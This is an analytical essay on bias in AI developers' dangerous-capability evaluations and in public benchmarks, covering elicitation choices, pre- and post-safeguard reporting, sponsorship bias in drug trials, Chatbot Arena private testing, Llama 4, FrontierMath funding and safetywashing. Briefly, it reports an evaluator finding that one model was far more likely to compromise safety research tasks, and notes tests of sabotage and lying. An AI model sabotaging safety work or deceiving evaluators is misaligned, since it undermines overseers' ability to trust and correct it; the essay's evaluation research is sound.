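Testers have the most discretion in elicitation, where the number of attempts they allow can determine whether a model crosses a safety threshold. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of single attempts, and its developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds at least 50% of the time. If testers allow one attempt, the model is far below the threshold. If they allow ten independent attempts and count the task as done when any of them works, its chance of success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, because it fails only if all ten attempts fail. Four attempts are enough to cross the threshold, since the chance of success is 49% with three and 59% with four.

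The calculation assumes that each attempt at a task has an independent 20% chance of success. If the 20% is instead an average over many tasks, and the model always solves a fifth of them and never solves the rest, ten attempts at a task succeed no more often than one. A careful developer would therefore report success for each task at several numbers of attempts.

The number of attempts a model should get at a test task depends on whether a user could recognise the successful one. An attacker can run ten pieces of code to see which breaks into a system, but a novice with ten protocols for making a virus would have to try them in a laboratory. Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts, reasoning that if a model succeeds even one time in ten, somebody could probably make it far more reliable with little effort. Stein-Perlman found that by 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI allowed only one attempt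 on tests of AI research. Google DeepMind had also started with one attempt, and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only such test. It later recalculated with several attempts and got about 0.72.

Tools and prompts can matter as much as repetition. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which 1 roughly matches a human expert, Anthropic reported 0.21 for one model and 0.24 for its successor. METR had earlier reported 0.51 for the older model. The apparent improvement of 0.03 between models was a tenth of the 0.30 gap between the two testers' results for the older one. Anthropic attributed its lower result to its internal infrastructure. Stein-Perlman suspects weaker elicitation, but acknowledges in *New website analyzing AI companies’ model evals* that METR's way of reporting the results is complicated and that he hasn't investigated it.

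The most extreme example is Meta's cybersecurity benchmark, on which better scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 100%. Meta had concluded from the low scores that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt computer attack and defence. In the benchmark's next edition, Meta listed the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation but kept the same method.

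### Conclusions that the results didn't support

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is about how developers draw conclusions from their test scores. OpenAI gave o3 four biology tests. On one, the model did so well that OpenAI said the test was nearing saturation, the point at which scores are too high to distinguish between models. On the others, it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, just short of the threshold for stronger safeguards. It didn't explain how it reached that judgement.

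Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model lacked dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, but it gave no human scores for comparison. Reed and colleagues added those scores and found that the model beat experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts took one of the tests in a harder format.

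Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 fell below its thresholds and repeatedly noted that the model was less capable than Opus 4. That comparison doesn't show that Sonnet 4 is safe, because Anthropic thought Opus 4 itself might be dangerous. In cybersecurity, OpenAI said its models couldn't do well enough on professional-level "capture the flag" exercises to be dangerous. But its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI never said what score it would have considered dangerous.

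The companies may still have been right. One reader of the review defended high thresholds because the tests don't require a model to keep track of a long project, so beating experts on short questions is weak evidence that it can do real work. The laboratory trial with 153 participants supports this view, since models from about that time made no significant difference to what novices completed. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly overtaken experts on most public biology question sets, so Anthropic's difficulty in drawing conclusions from its own quick biology tests is a general problem. The company has to rely on judgement instead, and an interest in releasing has the most influence there.

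Nobody in the discussion under the review identified themselves as answering for a company, so the nearest thing to a reply is the companies' later change of position. Stein-Perlman reports in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and were now arguing that safeguards kept the risk down. This was a substantial concession, but two things could explain its timing. The models had improved, and the safeguards were also ready, so companies could admit the danger without holding back a product.

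In a similar case, METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's 2026 report on Opus 4.6 inadequate, though it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR agreed largely because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports of such automation during months of public use.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. Simula's researchers found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because these depended on internal test set-ups, large computing budgets or configurations that customers can't use.

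Simula was more critical of Anthropic's framing. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included the finding in its system card but put it under a reassuring headline, which Simula considers the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence showed. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It also credits Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about how its models compare with others and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

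### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can test a model with its safeguards removed, which shows what it could do for someone who got past them, or with the safeguards on, which shows whether they work. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, wants companies to publish both. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, looked at what the main developers had disclosed by early 2025:

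| Developer and model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Scores | Scores |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether the model crossed thresholds | Nothing |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Nothing | Results, but no refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on weapons risks, version unclear | Same sentence |
| Alibaba, Qwen | Nothing | Basic results |
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | Nothing | Nothing |

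A company that publishes only one set of results can choose the more flattering one. If those results come from tests with the safeguards on, the model can look less able than it is, because refusals count as failures. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", yet the models kept refusing requests.

The two kinds of result also call for different responses. If a model has no dangerous ability but complies with dangerous requests, releasing it may be fine, although the developer should fix the safeguards before building a stronger one. If the model has a dangerous ability but reliably refuses to use it, the developer may be able to offer it through a monitored service, but must then guard it against theft and be careful about letting customers retrain it. Google at that time let customers retrain Gemini 1.5 on any data, which made its safeguards trivial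 to remove. A model that has a dangerous ability and doesn't reliably refuse isn't ready for any release.

FAR.AI tested this method on four models. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it used chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal, then rewrote them as requests that somebody building a chemical weapon might make. FAR.AI's summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), reports that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the mild questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two models would have looked equally risky on a test of knowledge alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro also refused reliably but got only 45% of the mild questions right, a difference from o1 that a test of refusals alone would have missed. Bowen and colleagues call this a demonstration of the method,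 not a formal safety evaluation.

Practice has improved since then, most visibly at Meta. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the company couldn't rule out "high risk" abilities in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity when the model had no safeguards. It then describes safeguards that, in Meta's judgement, reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", and gives this as the reason for releasing the model. Samadi, who studied the report on an earlier Muse Spark model, values this approach but observes that it makes the case for release depend on how well the company has tested its safeguards. Reporting both results therefore shifts the commercial pressure to the safeguard tests. A company can admit that the model is dangerous without safeguards and still release it if the safeguards pass, but testers who find no way around them may not have looked hard enough.

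### What sponsorship does to drug trials

No one has measured the effect of commercial interest on AI safety tests, but researchers have measured it in medicine for decades. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The usual checks for poor method didn't explain the difference, since sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of them and better on concealing from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment.

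Company-funded trials might report better results because companies pay for trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounted for this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, the drug company Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*, a study of two diabetes drugs, also found less favourable results for a drug when a competitor sponsored the trial.

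Oostrom traced most of the effect to selective publication. Manufacturers' trials were more likely to be published when their drug did well, and including the unpublished trials removed most of the effect. She found no evidence that sponsors had chosen doses, patients or trial lengths to favor their product. The effect was smaller after 2005, when leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

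Drug trials resemble AI safety tests in that the seller often pays for the test, runs it and decides what to report. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Drug sponsors want to show that a product works, whereas an AI safety test looks for harm, and Cochrane's evidence on harms comes from only four papers, with a result compatible with a large effect in either direction. The main mechanism of bias also differs. A drug company can leave a whole trial unpublished, but a large AI developer usually publishes one report for each major model, so any selection has to come from the tests and snapshots the report leaves out.

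Other differences suggest the bias could be worse in AI. Drug companies work under regulators, use standard outcome measures and register trials in advance, yet the sponsorship effect appeared even in double-blind trials. AI developers have much more freedom to choose their test methods. But millions of people can try a model the day it is released, so outsiders may expose an exaggerated safety claim faster than they would a weak antidepressant.

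The most useful parallel is Cochrane's finding that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. Stein-Perlman and Simula describe the same problem in AI, where reports include the data but summarize it too favorably.

### Reasons to expect bias in the other direction

Developers publish many findings that embarrass them. Anthropic itself published the seven-fold rise that troubled Simula's researchers. In the same card, it reported that the new models had got worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm and had room to improve on child safety. Anthropic's *Pilot Risk Report* (2025) cautions that "we lack high confidence in our elicitation" of a model's sabotage abilities. Google DeepMind published a recalculated score that made its own model look nearly five times as capable at AI research.

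A developer's admission of a flaw in its own model is better evidence of good faith when it obliges the company to do something. Anthropic, for example, applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a weapons threshold. Admitting a flaw that won't delay the launch makes a company look candid but does little harm to its business.

Alarming results can also be good publicity. Leicht points out that a frightening capability is still a capability, and developers can amplify such findings through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature in system cards. Leicht thinks outside evaluators have the same incentive, since the press and social media reward dramatic findings about what a model can do. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, compares AI companies' safety research with the tobacco industry's, but admits that the analogy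 has limits because some AI leaders emphasise the dangers of their own products. One cynical explanation she gives is that a company that stresses how hard the risks are to manage may persuade regulators that only the company can manage them.

The direction of the bias probably depends on what is being tested. Customers will pay for a model that finds flaws in software, so a high score helps sell the model even though it also raises a safety concern. Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have "the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released" could serve as either a warning or an advertisement. Few legitimate customers want help with weaponising a virus, and nobody wants an assistant that lies about its work. Developers' incentive to report reassuring results should therefore be strongest in tests of weapons capabilities and of propensities such as lying,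 and weakest in cybersecurity tests. This is a guess based on incentives, and nobody has checked it against the data.

### Telling bias from ordinary error

The low scores that Stein-Perlman collected could reflect either commercial bias or honest mistakes, because weak elicitation can only lower a capability score. A hurried tester with no stake in the outcome would also underrate models, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a significant shortage of high-quality tests across the field.

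Cases where the tester's interest changes are more informative. Meta's benchmark badly underrated GPT-4 Turbo, a rival's product, so the most likely cause was poor method (although Meta may also benefit if people think language models in general are harmless). Anyone with access to a developer's records could make a sharper check by comparing the effort the developer puts into danger tests with the effort it puts into the benchmarks in its launch announcement. If the same model gets better tools and more attempts when a high score helps sales, lack of skill can't explain the weaker danger tests.

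Timing can also help distinguish bias from an honest mistake. OpenAI ran the Virology Capabilities Test on o3 in a format where the model picks one correct answer, and found no improvement over o1, with both at 59%. In a harder format, where the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a real gain that the easier format had hidden. But the test's makers published their recommendation of the harder format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI's choice looks like an honest mistake.

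Two other patterns would suggest bias. One is many models falling just below a threshold and few just above it, though detecting this would require thresholds fixed in advance and many more models than any company has released. The other is developers re-examining alarming results more often than reassuring ones. Anthropic's staff survey is a documented instance and Google DeepMind's upward correction is a counterexample, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

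The most direct evidence would come from copying Oostrom's design, with the developer and an outsider running the same test on the same model. The RE-Bench comparison comes close, but the two testers used different set-ups. A fair comparison would give the outsider the same model snapshot, tools and time as the developer.

Registering tests in advance would probably be cheaper. Reed and colleagues ask developers to publish, before they have the results, an indicative list of findings that would signal a higher level of risk. They don't think the list needs to be binding, because companies should be free to change their minds as evidence comes in. If developers also listed every test they planned to run, readers could see which ones the final report left out. If reported results became noticeably more alarming once companies began registering tests, by more than improvements in the models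 could explain, the difference would be a rough measure of the earlier bias.

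## How developers raise their scores on public benchmarks

Developers usually want high scores on public benchmarks, which customers and investors use to compare models, but low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, where weak elicitation helps them. Better models get higher benchmark scores, but a score can also rise without a matching gain for users.

### Training for the test

The crudest way to raise a benchmark score is to train the model on the test questions, which researchers call contamination. This can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the internet, where many benchmarks are available.

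A developer can also train a model on the tested skill without seeing any test questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues call this "training to the test task" in *Strategic Evaluation*. If a popular benchmark consists of maths problems in English, a developer can write thousands of new ones and train on those. The model really does get better at English maths problems, but users might have preferred the developer to spend that effort elsewhere, such as on other languages. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't prevent this kind of training.

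Developers can also raise a model's score by teaching it to phrase answers in the form that the scoring program accepts. In April 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this raised the overall score of Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 and that of the larger Llama 4 Maverick by only one point, although neither model had changed.

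Developers also choose which comparisons to show. OpenAI published a score for o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran the test himself and got a much lower score. Reiter (2025), an academic who blogged about the dispute, thinks OpenAI could perhaps justify its test set-up, but he considers the score meaningless for ranking o1 against systems that others had tested differently.

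### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer can raise its expected score just by measuring several models and publishing the best result. Suppose it has made ten variants of a model, each with a true score of 1,200. Each measurement has a standard error of 10 points, so about two thirds of measured scores will fall between 1,190 and 1,210. Each variant has an even chance of scoring below 1,200, but the chance that all ten will is only 1 in 1,024. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true score, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 1,215.

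Each additional variant adds less to the expected gain, which is about 6 points with two variants, about 20 with 27, and about 22 with 50.

In practice the variants also differ in quality. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points as well, the best measured score will be about 22 points above the average. About half of that lead will be real, so the developer will have found a better model, but the score will exaggerate how good it is.

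### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is a website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model *i* a positive strength π_i and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at π_i / (π_i + π_j). It reports these strengths on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of the time. Models' ratings are so close together that this small lead can move a model up several places.

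In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also sampled live comparisons to identify unreleased models on the site. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Arena let developers keep private scores unpublished, so a developer could test many variants and put only the highest-scoring one on the public leaderboard.

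Several members of the team worked for Cohere, which makes competing models and had been unhappy with how rarely its own appeared on the site. Their position also let them submit two identical copies of one Cohere model as an experiment, without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

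Arena replied, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error. The margins were about 20 points either way, implying a standard error of around 10, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable. But Arena's reply doesn't address the complaint, because a developer that publishes the best of several measurements is exploiting this random variation.

Arena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated the benefit of private testing, and Arena objected that they chose the amount of variation between models arbitrarily. Their paper also gives two figures that are hard to reconcile: a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary, and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote. It added that helping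 developers find their best model is good, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. By its count, Cohere had tested more unreleased models in 2025 than OpenAI or xAI.

Private testing also gives developers data about what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 30% combined. This data is useful because questions recur. Of the questions in Cohere's December 2024 sample, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

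To see how much the data could help, the team trained three versions of a small model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users with answers judged by another AI model, and on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
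|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on ArenaHard but didn't improve its general knowledge. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with no human voters, so the result isn't evidence about the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation comes from existing models, though, and might weaken for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment shows that such training can produce a large, narrow gain on a closely related test, but not how far the model would have risen on Arena itself.

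Arena has since changed some of its rules. In December 2025 it marked a new model's score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Its policy dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, labels any model first tested anonymously "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. Arena now also lists the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost disappeared from voting, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired.

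Singh and colleagues most wanted Arena to publish every private score and to cap private testing, perhaps at three variants at a time. Arena's latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither change. It still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model. New votes correct the resulting bias only gradually if the old votes still count. For example, if a model wins its place with 3,000 votes and then receives 2,000 new ones, about three fifths of the original exaggeration remains.

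Arena has also become a business whose customers are the developers. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that Arena evaluates models for OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. The company told Pulse 2.0 that its annualised revenue passed $30 million within four months of launching its first commercial product in September 2025. This gives Arena a reason to keep large developers happy, although it also has to keep its rankings credible if it wants anyone to pay for them.

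### Llama 4

*The Llama 4 herd*, Meta's announcement of 5 April 2025, advertised Llama 4 Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put it in second place, but Meta released a different version for download.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. The experimental version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted than those of other models, and often used emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for style, the model fell from second to fifth. The standard Maverick later ranked 32nd, though The Decoder cautions that the differences between models were often marginal and that some older models ranked above widely used newer ones.

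In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena also promised to update its policies. Its current rules allow a developer to list a model shortly before release only if the developer confirms in writing that the public will get the same model. LMArena removes the model if the released version differs.

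Meta had disclosed that the version of Llama 4 it submitted to the Arena was experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules didn't explicitly ban customised models. Meta told reporters that it experiments with many variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained on test sets. He attributed users' reports of uneven quality to services that were still setting up the model.

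Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. LeCun was one of Meta's most senior scientists, but he had played almost no part in the Llama project since the first version, so his account isn't first-hand. If he is right, the announcement presented a combination of strengths that no single model had.

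### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of maths problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, but in December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25%. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public the same day.

Many of the mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath hadn't known that OpenAI funded it. A contractor complained in a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that contributors had expected the questions and answers to stay fully private, with only Epoch AI running the test. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. According to Fortune (2025), he acknowledged that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had verbally agreed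 not to train on them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI set aside as a holdout. That holdout wasn't ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model".

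A developer that has a test's answers may not train on them, but it can still benefit by using the test to choose between versions of a model. The contractor had heard second-hand that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which can mean choosing between versions in this way. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Nobody outside the company could check this, and Epoch AI had little to enforce because the agreement was verbal.

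Epoch AI now discloses the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access on the benchmark's main page. It also sells access to the programs that check solutions for a later *FrontierMath* benchmark of unsolved problems, but commits to offering that access uniformly and giving no customer exclusive access.

### Why hiding the test might help

Private holdouts are the usual remedy because they stop developers from training on the questions or using them to select a model. Truong and colleagues argue that secrecy can also change which skills a developer works on, including skills the evaluator cannot test.

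They describe a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models that do well on every task that matters to society, but knows about only some of those tasks. The developer wants a high score and often knows about tasks the evaluator has missed. The evaluator announces how it will choose the test tasks, the developer trains a model, and the evaluator then tests it.

Suppose that coding, maths, medical advice and translation matter equally, but the evaluator can test only coding and maths. The developer has 100 hours to divide among the four skills, and its score on each is ten times the square root of the hours it spends on that skill. If the evaluator publishes the list of skills it tests, the developer spends 50 hours on each of those two and scores about 71 on both. It scores zero on the other two, so its average across all four is about 35.

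Now suppose the evaluator keeps the list secret and draws one task from it at random. If the developer thinks all four skills are equally likely to come up, it spends 25 hours on each and scores 50 on each. The published score falls from 71 to 50, but the average across the skills that matter rises from 35 to 50. Medical advice and translation improve even though the evaluator has no test for either, because the developer thought the list covered more skills than it did.

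The result therefore depends on what the developer believes about the test. If it guesses that the secret list contains only coding and maths, keeping the list secret does not help. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most 4B × d, where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. d measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the tasks' real importance, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. This guarantee is fairly weak because the loss can never exceed B, so the formula is informative only when d is below a quarter.

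Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. In the repeated version of the game, the developer sees each task after the evaluator has used it, and gradually learns what the evaluator cares about. A score based on one random task is very noisy, so a useful leaderboard needs more tasks per round, which reveals them faster. Suppose 400 tasks matter and the developer starts with accurate beliefs. The theoretical guarantee becomes uninformative after about 13 rounds if each round reveals ten tasks, or after about 133 rounds if each reveals one.

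Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators keep correcting the test by adding tasks it has missed, which they can find through user complaints and audits. An evaluator who does this quickly can safely reveal more of the test. In their simulations, based on the results of 48 AI models on a large question set, the worst policy was to publish many tasks and update rarely, which they think many benchmarks do by default. But adding tasks is slow. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks from Stanford, added only about 20 in five years.

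Hidden tests are also harder for outsiders to check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes the risks of relying on private evaluators, including Arena, whose rankings may favour models that have overfitted to the formats and subjects popular there. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update to its FrontierMath benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Only 12 of the current 338 problems are public, and secrecy probably made the errors harder to find.

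### A simulated market with hidden tests

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a whole market to explore how hidden tests might affect it. The simulation contains six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Language models play the developers, funders and regulator, deciding each month how to spend money or whether to intervene. The consumers follow fixed rules, and the researchers repeated the experiment with fixed rules for everyone.

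Each simulated AI model has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Each benchmark assigns weights to these areas, and consumers have their own weights. The simulation measures the gap between a model's published score and how well it satisfies the consumers whose needs most resemble that benchmark. A large positive gap means that the model satisfies these consumers much less than its score would lead them to expect.

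When the researchers replaced 13 public benchmarks with private ones, the gap narrowed on ten and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The clinical gap, for example, widened because the benchmark was meant to test mostly knowledge, but its private version shifted some of that weight to reasoning. Developers had invested heavily in reasoning because it raised scores on many other benchmarks, so their clinical scores rose even though their models were no better for clinicians.

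The simulation doesn't really test whether secrecy makes developers broaden their efforts. Dave and colleagues modeled a private test mainly by giving it slightly different weights, which stood in for contamination and similar effects. When they changed only the reporting and kept the weights the same, the consistent pattern disappeared. In the runs with fixed rules, at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently, and on 11 of the 13 benchmarks the change in the abilities themselves was indistinguishable from zero.

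The results also depend on which other benchmarks are in the market. When the initial set included a benchmark on professional expertise, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the fixed-rule runs. For consumers who care mostly about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening.

Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. It doesn't measure the real market, and they say it doesn't predict one either. An evaluator can easily check the hypothesis about weights on a real benchmark by running the same models on the public and private questions. If models that are strong in one area do unexpectedly well on the private questions, those questions may test a different mix of skills from the benchmark's stated one.

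## Which results count when tests are many and disagree?

Benchmarks can disagree even when no developer has gamed them, and someone then has to decide what to do. Researchers have built hundreds of safety tests without agreeing on which should count most. Running more tests helps less than one might expect, because some rank models largely by general ability, and others share a name but measure different things. Combining them into one score doesn't resolve the disagreement, because whoever picks the weights can change which model ranks first.

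### Hundreds of tests of uneven quality

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026, 57 of them in 2023. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210. Solanke classes only seven of the 195 as popular, meaning that they have become community standards or are heavily cited. The catalogue lists 165 as English-only and 137 as having stale code repositories.

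The most thorough check on quality is *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which covers language-model benchmarks in general. Bean, Kearns and colleagues narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine specialists then answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what it claimed to measure, how its makers chose and scored the tasks, and what they concluded.

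| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the test with others of something similar | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions the makers gave were of something contested, such as "harmlessness". The shares are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers had an agreement score of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers papers only up to 2024, so it can't show whether practice has improved since.

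The missing error estimates matter most when results conflict. Suppose two equally good models each have a 70% chance of answering any given question correctly, and both take a 200-question test. Each score has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the gap between them has a standard error of about 4.6 points if the errors are independent. More than a quarter of the time, one model will outscore the other by at least five points. Many apparent disagreements between benchmarks could be this kind of noise, but readers can't tell which ones without error estimates.

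Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they examined (81%) test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Only two could reveal unforeseen risks. In 166 (79%), the main measure is a pass-or-fail rate, which counts minor and serious failures the same. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

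A failure rate also leaves out how often people make the request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the two, and try it on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 80.6% of test requests about violence and extremism and 84.8% of those about sexual content. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, 0.79% of requests fell into the violent category and 5.93% into the sexual one. The model would therefore answer about 150 violent requests and 900 sexual ones in every 100,000 requests of all kinds. (The paper's table appears to swap these two results.) But one useful answer to somebody planning an attack could do more harm than all 900 sexual ones, so anyone using these numbers also needs an estimate of severity, which most benchmarks don't supply.

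### Do many tests give many facts?

Twenty tests may provide much less independent information about a model than their number suggests, because their results can overlap. Researchers measure the overlap between two tests by correlating how they rank the same set of models. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If every pair among *k* tests has correlation *r*, their average carries about as much independent information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) unrelated tests. Twenty tests are therefore equivalent to about 1.9 unrelated tests if the correlation is 0.5, and about 1.2 if it is 0.8.

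Overlap between tests can be useful. If twenty honesty tests agree because they all measure honesty well, the reader has one well-established fact. Overlap is a problem when the tests agree because they all measure something else.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave each model a general capability score and measured how strongly those scores correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks. On many benchmarks the correlation was strong. A developer could therefore raise its "safety" score just by building a more capable model, which it was going to do anyway. The paper calls it safetywashing when a developer presents such a gain as progress on safety.

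They propose measuring every safety benchmark's correlation with capability, and preferring metrics designed to cancel out capability. One of their examples is measuring how accurately a model estimates its chance of being right. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Suppose one model gets 90% of questions right and always states 90% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. A weaker model that gets 60% right and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24. Both models' stated confidence matches their success rate, but the Brier score favours the one that gets more questions right. Calibration error, which compares stated confidence with the actual success rate, is zero for both.

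In the largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or depended too much on how a model formatted its answers. On the rest, rankings for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same concept. That supports the earlier finding, except that the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. More capable models tended to do worse on those tests, so a developer couldn't use them to safetywash.

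Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often disagreed. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between them were frequently near zero or negative. Several safety tests may therefore measure the same capability, while two tests with the same label give conflicting results.

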